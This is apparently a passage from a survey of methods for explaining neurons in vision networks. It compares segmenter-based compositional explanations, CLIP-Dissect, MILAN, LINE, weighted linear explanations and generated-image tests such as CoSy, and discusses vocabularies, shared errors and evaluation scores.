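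Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels of pool tables and 200 pixels of the lamps above them. If a careful annotator marks only the tables as "pool table", that concept has an IoU of 1,000/1,200, or 0.83. With human masks, "pool table OR lamp" would have an IoU close to 1, and the explanation would show that the neuron also responds to lamps. If the segmenter includes those lamps in its "pool table" mask, "pool table" alone would have an IoU of 1, and the explanation would omit the lamps. Someone auditing the network for this kind of shortcut would miss it, and the higher IoU would make them more confident that nothing was wrong.

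La Rosa and Gilpin don't test for this directly, but one of their results suggests that a segmenter's training can matter more than its vocabulary. OpenSeed and the closed model were both trained on COCO and use the same type of image encoder. For the Places365 network in range 5, they have nearly the same IoU (0.064 and 0.065), recall (0.215 and 0.213) and precision (0.110 and 0.109), although only OpenSeed could use ADE20K's names. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that the two models may mark the same regions and differ only in the labels they assign. The close averages could also be a coincidence, and the bird classifier's scores for the two models are further apart.

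Comparing several segmenters wouldn't rule out a shared mistake, because many of them rely on CLIP and on similar training photographs. The ADE20K images allow a better check because they have both human and model masks. A researcher could test whether the neuron is unusually active on the pixels that the segmenter labels "pool table" and the annotator doesn't. If it is, a person could look at those pixels to see whether the annotator missed some tables or the segmenter and the network share an error.

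In their statement on the paper's wider effects, La Rosa and Gilpin say that a segmenter may introduce biases that are as hard to detect as those in human annotations. That may be true of biases in general, but shared errors seem a greater risk with a segmenter, because a person outlining a pool table is unlikely to include the lamp. La Rosa and Gilpin also point out that someone could tamper with a segmenter so that the masks look normal but the explanations change.

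### Segmenters that answer one phrase at a time

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, present a segmenter from Meta that works differently. It takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and marks everything in the image that matches it. A separate part of the model estimates whether the concept is present at all, so the answer can be an empty mask. Nobody seems to have published compositional formulas based on its masks yet, but it would remove several of the constraints above:

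- The mask for "cat" doesn't depend on whether "animal" is also in the list, so general and specific names need no separate subsets.
- Adding a name leaves the other masks alone, which restores the guarantee for an exact search.
- No pixel has to take an unsuitable name.
- The list can be longer than memory would allow for a joint comparison, because the phrases can run in batches.

Computing time becomes the main constraint instead. Carion and colleagues report about 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor. If each phrase took that long on each image, searching for Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts in the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K would take about 18 hours, or less if the program reused the calculations that depend only on the image.

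SAM 3's training data included 4 million different phrases. AI models proposed phrases and masks, and other AI models trained on human decisions checked many of the results. Human annotators concentrated on the cases that failed. The phrases cover far more concepts than Broden, but mistakes by earlier models can enter the training data. Phrases can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which could be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. For their tests, they collected annotations from three experts and accepted more than one interpretation. Someone reading a formula that contains "mirror" couldn't tell whether the segmenter had included the frame.

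Separate masks can also contradict each other. Chen and colleagues show an image in which the masks for "sofa" and "towel" overlap. The formula "sofa AND towel" would then have a non-empty mask, so a search could choose it to explain a neuron even though no object is both. They also found that synonyms can produce different masks. If "cushion" and "pillow" were both in the list, the search would pick whichever fit the neuron better.

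They address this by comparing the names again. At each position, they convert the similarities between the image and all the names into shares that add up to 1, and combine these with SAM 3's own scores. They also pool the evidence from several synonyms for each name. This raised the mean IoU with ADE20K's human masks from 31.8% to 38.3%. But each mask again depends on the rest of the list, since every added name takes some of the share from the others. For neuron explanations, a user would have to choose between more accurate masks and masks that don't change when the vocabulary does.

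SAM 3 doesn't solve the problem with patterns either. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that, without further training, the model scored 0.035 and 0.013 out of 1 for finding edges on two standard datasets. When the researchers set the model's estimate of whether the concept was present to 1, the scores rose to 0.340 and 0.532. The model evidently carries some information about edges but tends to predict that none are present. An empty mask for "edges" could therefore make a neuron in an early layer look unrelated to edges.

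The closest use of SAM 3 so far is on sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, looks for these features inside SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 20 objects, the procedure generates pictures of the object, segments it with SAM 3, and shrinks the masks to the size of the activation grid. It then ranks the features by how much more active they are on that object than on the other objects, and keeps the smallest set that separates object from background nearly as well as all the features together.

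Unlike a compositional explanation, this search starts with a word and looks for matching features, so it can't reveal what an unexplained feature responds to. Baker goes beyond overlap scores by suppressing the chosen features and checking whether the object disappears from newly generated pictures. The results still depend on the segmenter, though. When SAM 3 finds no object in a picture, the procedure treats the whole picture as background, so an object that SAM 3 missed counts against the features that detect it.

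## Matching neurons to text without concept masks

A segmenter has to draw a mask for every concept before the search for a formula can begin. Another group of methods skips the masks and looks for text that matches the images on which a neuron is active. Many use a vision-language embedding such as CLIP's to measure how well a word matches a whole image. These methods can run much faster, but most make little use of where in the image the neuron responds.

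### Choosing from a word list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, start with a network, a set of unlabeled images and a list of words. The procedure has three steps:

1. CLIP converts every image and every word into a vector. The inner product of image vector I_i and word vector T_j gives their similarity, P_ij = I_i · T_j. These values form a table with one row per image and one column per word.
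2. The network processes the same images, and the program averages each activation map so that the neuron has one number per image.
3. The program compares the neuron's numbers with every column of the table. The word with the best-matching column becomes the label.

Labeling five layers of a ResNet-50 this way took less than four minutes, while compositional explanations would have taken more than 14 hours on the same hardware.

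The results depend heavily on how step 3 measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. Averaged over four sets of probing images, plain cosine similarity found the right name for 10% of these neurons, while their preferred score, SoftWPMI, found it for 77%. SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It converts each row of the table into shares that add up to 1, then gives higher scores to words with large shares in those images and lower scores to words that also suit other neurons in the layer.

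A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer. If half of them responded to dogs, "dog" would become a weaker candidate for each of those neurons. The label also depends on the rest of the word list, because each word's score is a share of the same total.

Oikarinen and Weng also varied the word list while keeping the images fixed. The table shows how similar the chosen labels were to the correct class names for the output neurons of a ResNet-50. A score of 1 means they were identical.

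| Word list | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.526 |
| The network's own 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

The last list is one-twentieth the size of the one above it, but it contains all the correct answers and nothing else. A list's contents matter more than its length, and nobody has a list of correct answers for neurons in the middle of a network. Adding a missing word takes one line in a text file, but someone has to think of the word first.

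The choice of images mattered at least as much as the size of the word list. With 20,000 words, the similarity fell from 0.526 on ImageNet photographs to 0.366 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Cutting the list to 3,000 words lowered it only to 0.416.

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used it to find the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A method based on masks couldn't do this, because a concept with no pixels has an IoU of zero. CLIP-Dissect presumably can because the images CLIP represents as most similar to a heron are also the ones that most activate the heron neuron. When the two sets of images differ, CLIP-Dissect still returns a word, but a person can't check it against herons in the probing images because there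 are none.

Methods that don't use masks can also label neurons with proxy concepts. CLIP-Dissect labeled one first-layer neuron "zebra", although the neuron probably detects stripes, and another "underwater", although that one probably detects blue. The concept list apparently included "stripes", since a neuron in another network received that label, so a missing word doesn't explain the "zebra" error. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such errors to CLIP-Dissect's difficulty in separating a concept from the objects that tend to appear with it.

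### Generating a description

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) present MILAN, a method that writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. One of their neurons is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. A formula over ADE20K's objects can't express that relation.

MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active region of each one highlighted. Let E be this set and d a possible description. The method looks for a description with high pointwise mutual information,

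PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The first probability is the chance that a person would describe these regions with d, and the second is the chance that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. The subtraction favors descriptions that fit this neuron better than they fit neurons in general.

Hernandez and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.2, because the full penalty also discourages words like "the" and produces awkward sentences. This weight affects how specific the descriptions are. In an invented example, people would describe a set of regions as "animals" with probability 0.3 and as "dogs' ears" with probability 0.06. Over all neurons, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001. With the full penalty, "dogs' ears" scores higher, at 4.1 against 1.1 for "animals", using natural logarithms. With a weight of 0.2, "animals" scores higher, at −0.7 against −1.4. The two scores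 are equal at a weight of about 0.35.

Two trained models estimate the probabilities, and both learned from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues asked three people to describe each of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. The annotators wrote phrases instead of drawing outlines, and MILAN can then describe neurons in networks the annotators never saw. Its descriptions are less accurate when the content is unfamiliar. It described a neuron that responds to brass instruments and other things as "noodle dishes", and one that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns".

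On four networks held out from training, MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions more closely than those of earlier methods did. On a measure that compares the meanings of the words in two texts, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and compositional explanations between 0.01 and 0.03.

A formula that joins nouns with OR and AND NOT doesn't look much like a sentence, so it scores badly even if it picks out the right pixels. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that formulas describe neurons worse than single words do. The vocabularies also differed. Hernandez and colleagues note that Network Dissection used several segmentation models with a large vocabulary, while compositional explanations used a fixed dataset with fewer concepts.

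A practical test gives better evidence that the descriptions are useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures, half of which had the class name printed in a corner. They then searched MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 neurons out of 1,024 whose descriptions contained at least one of these words. On test pictures with random class names in the corner, the network's accuracy was 58.8%. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised it by 4.9 percentage points. They already knew what to look for, but they didn't have to collect labeled pictures of text to find the neurons.

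Later captioning models haven't improved much on MILAN's agreement with people. *DeViL* (2023) reports average scores of 0.382 for its own model, 0.381 for the captioning model ClipCap and 0.362 for MILAN.

### Three senses of "open"

Papers describe both CLIP-Dissect and MILAN as free of a fixed vocabulary, but in different senses. CLIP-Dissect is open because a user may list any word, and MILAN because it may generate any sentence. "Open" can also mean that a program can recognize any visual pattern.

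*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that is open in the second sense. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the language model uses the record of how strongly the neuron responded to propose the next concept. The method needs no word list or extra training. The record also shows whether quite different concepts activated the neuron, which helps to identify polysemantic neurons.

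| Method | Source of the words | May a user list any word? | Can it generate sentences? | Patterns it can recognize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional explanations with human masks | annotators | no | no | those that annotators outlined |
| Compositional explanations with open-vocabulary segmentation | the user | yes | no | those the segmenter can mark |
| CLIP-Dissect | the user | yes | no | those CLIP can match to a listed word |
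| MILAN | a captioning model | there is no list | yes | those it learned to describe from human examples |
| LINE | a language model | there is no list | yes | those the models can name and draw |

None of these methods is open in the third sense. For the rails neuron, a user could add "vertical rails" to CLIP-Dissect's list, and MILAN or LINE could produce the phrase unprompted. Whether any of them would output it depends on how well the underlying models associate the phrase with the images. All of them could fail to describe a pattern that has no name, such as an unusual combination of curvature and contrast.

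### Can a text encoder represent a formula?

CLIP-Dissect could score "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as easily as "river" if its text encoder could handle logic. Oikarinen and Weng tried a simpler method, placing two words next to each other without a connective and using CLIP to score the pair as one text. To save time, they paired only the 100 best single words for each neuron, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. They call the first results promising but say the method needs to become more consistent and efficient.

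To match a formula, the encoder also has to keep track of which color belongs to which object and which words a NOT applies to. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested the first ability in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?* (2022). They gave CLIP a picture and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption 59% of the time when the captions differed in how objects were related and 62% when they differed in which object had which property, compared with 50% for guessing.

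Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised the scores to 81% for relations and 71% for properties by fine-tuning CLIP with captions whose words they had swapped. The test uses much the same kind of swap, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of text. Even at 71%, an encoder would often confuse "white cat or black sofa" with "black cat or white sofa".

Vision-language models also handle negation unreliably. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a benchmark of about 79,000 examples and found that models often did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on millions of artificial captions with negations could raise recall by 10% in image searches with negated queries, and accuracy by 28% on multiple-choice questions with negated captions.

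Neither study tested explanations of neurons, but a formula is probably harder than the captions they used, because it can combine several concepts with more than one connective. This is another reason to score each concept separately and have a program apply the connectives.

### Adding up single concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, combine such scores by weights. Their explanation predicts a neuron's activation on image x as

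s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that the image shows concept c, and each weight indicates how strongly that concept raises the prediction. The probabilities come either from human labels for whole images or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

SigLIP scores each concept separately instead of dividing a total of 1 among them, so adding a concept doesn't change the other scores. The program finds the weights by regression, then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or when no other concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02 on a separate set of images. The explanations for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 averaged between four and five concepts.

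The main argument for weights is that they describe both strong and weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng switched off neurons in a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the network's predictions for 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection missed the dogs, while the weighted explanation covered both the strong and weak responses.

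Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums to formulas because a sum predicts how strongly a neuron will activate, and because finding weights is faster than searching for connectives. They also think La Rosa and colleagues' five formulas, with up to 15 concepts in all, are hard to understand. But they didn't run compositional explanations in their experiments, so they haven't shown that sums describe the same neurons better.

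A sum also can't replace AND. If "cat" and "white" each have a weight of 1, a white cat scores 2, while a black cat and a white wall each score 1. A neuron that computes "cat AND white" would respond only to the white cat. The search also favors concepts with high positive weights, so it is unlikely to produce anything like NOT.

To compare explanations, Oikarinen and Weng had a vision-language model, which they call the simulator, predict activations on new images using only the explanation. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The table gives the average correlations for the ResNet-18 with two simulators.

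| Explanation | SigLIP as simulator | CLIP as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| MILAN | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.221 | 0.195 |
| Weighted sum, human labels | 0.339 | 0.283 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP scores | 0.437 | 0.315 |

The weighted sums do best with both simulators, but they have the advantage of using several concepts, while the other methods use one label or phrase. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP as the simulator shrinks the lead of SigLIP's scores over human labels from 0.098 to 0.033, so some of that lead probably came from using related models to write and check the explanations. A word that both models misinterpret in the same way would look like a good explanation, much as a mistake shared by a segmenter and the probed network can raise the IoU.

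Even the best explanations leave most of the variation in activations unexplained, since a correlation of 0.437 accounts for only about 19% of it. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a ResNet-50 neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's results changed. The SigLIP version scored 0.073 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect.

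They also tested three concept lists on the ResNet-50. The original list of 8,438 ImageNet labels, Broden labels and common nouns gave a correlation of 0.377. A longer list of 20,000 common English words gave 0.356, perhaps because it lacked precise names such as dog breeds and included more irrelevant words. ImageNet's class names alone gave 0.338. Keeping the original list but scoring the concepts with CLIP instead of SigLIP lowered the correlation to 0.324, a larger drop than either alternative list caused.

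### Testing explanations with generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that earlier methods can't establish whether a neuron encodes the concept they assign to it. One way to check is to show the neuron new images of the concept. Dalal and colleagues used pictures from Google Images, and Kopf and colleagues used an image generator. Kopf and colleagues' test, CoSy, generates 50 pictures from an explanation and compares the neuron's activations on them with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy's AUC score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does.

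For output neurons, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The next table gives results for 50 neurons near the end of each of six networks.

| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
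| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

These scores don't show whether AND, OR and NOT improve an explanation, because none of them is for a formula. INVERT can build formulas, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept, and they didn't run Mu and Andreas's method. INVERT may also have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC, which is also the measure in this table.

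The generator probably favors some vocabularies over others. Kopf and colleagues tested it on the class names of ImageNet and Places365, which are mostly concrete things and places. INVERT used labels from the networks' training data, and CLIP-Dissect's list included the same labels. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues think these phrases contributed to MILAN's low scores, but also argue that a good explanation should be easy for people to understand.

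MILAN's low scores are hard to interpret. It agreed best with human descriptions but came last in both CoSy and the simulator test. Its phrases may fit the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly without capturing the neuron's general behavior, or the models used for scoring may handle phrases like "white areas" worse than object names like "beagle". Low scores for early layers are ambiguous in the same way, because neurons there tend to detect patterns rather than objects.

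CoSy uses AUC, so it also shares INVERT's weakness of not penalizing concepts that are too narrow. For a neuron that responds equally to all dogs, "beagle" would score about as well as "dog". An explanation that names only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to could likewise score highly. LINE would have the same limitation if it stopped at the first concept that strongly activated the neuron. LINE would probably do well in CoSy whatever its other merits, because it already uses generated pictures to choose its concepts.

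CoSy might still work for formulas if researchers split each one into separate prompts. A prompt containing "not blue" could easily produce something blue, because Kopf and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images, and it relies on text encoders from the CLIP family. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", researchers could instead generate brown water, green rivers and blue rivers separately. Only the first two should activate the neuron.

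### Does location matter?

La Rosa and Gilpin didn't compare their formulas with these methods. They say that no established protocol exists for doing so and that a fair comparison would require substantial changes. They also argue that these methods can't measure spatial alignment, which is the overlap between where a neuron is active and where a concept appears, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

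The two groups do measure different things. CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map before matching it to a word, so it loses the same information about position as INVERT does. MILAN is a partial exception because it uses information about which regions are active, but it doesn't measure how well those regions coincide with the thing it names.

How much this matters depends on the layer. A ResNet averages the last convolutional layer's activation maps before making its prediction, so the final step receives how active each neuron was overall but not where it was active. La Rosa and Gilpin's main experiments use this layer, and a method that predicts the average therefore describes what the rest of the network receives. Location is still useful evidence about what caused the activity.

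The network does use location in earlier layers, and methods that ignore it do worse there. With weighted SigLIP scores, the correlation between predicted and real activations in the ResNet-18 fell from 0.437 in the last group of layers to 0.257 in the first. With CLIP-Dissect, it fell from 0.221 to 0.060. Oikarinen and Weng attribute part of the drop to their simulator, which can't predict activity at particular positions. They suggest applying weighted sums to pixels or small regions, with probabilities from Broden's labels or an open-vocabulary segmentation model, though this would take more computation.

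The two methods can still be compared, even though their goals differ. A segmenter could mark CLIP-Dissect's chosen word in every probing image, so that the word's IoU could be compared with the formula's. The share of each image that a formula covers could also be used to predict the neuron's average activation. Running both tests on held-out images would show how much a formula gains from using location and how much it loses by ignoring the strength of the neuron's response.
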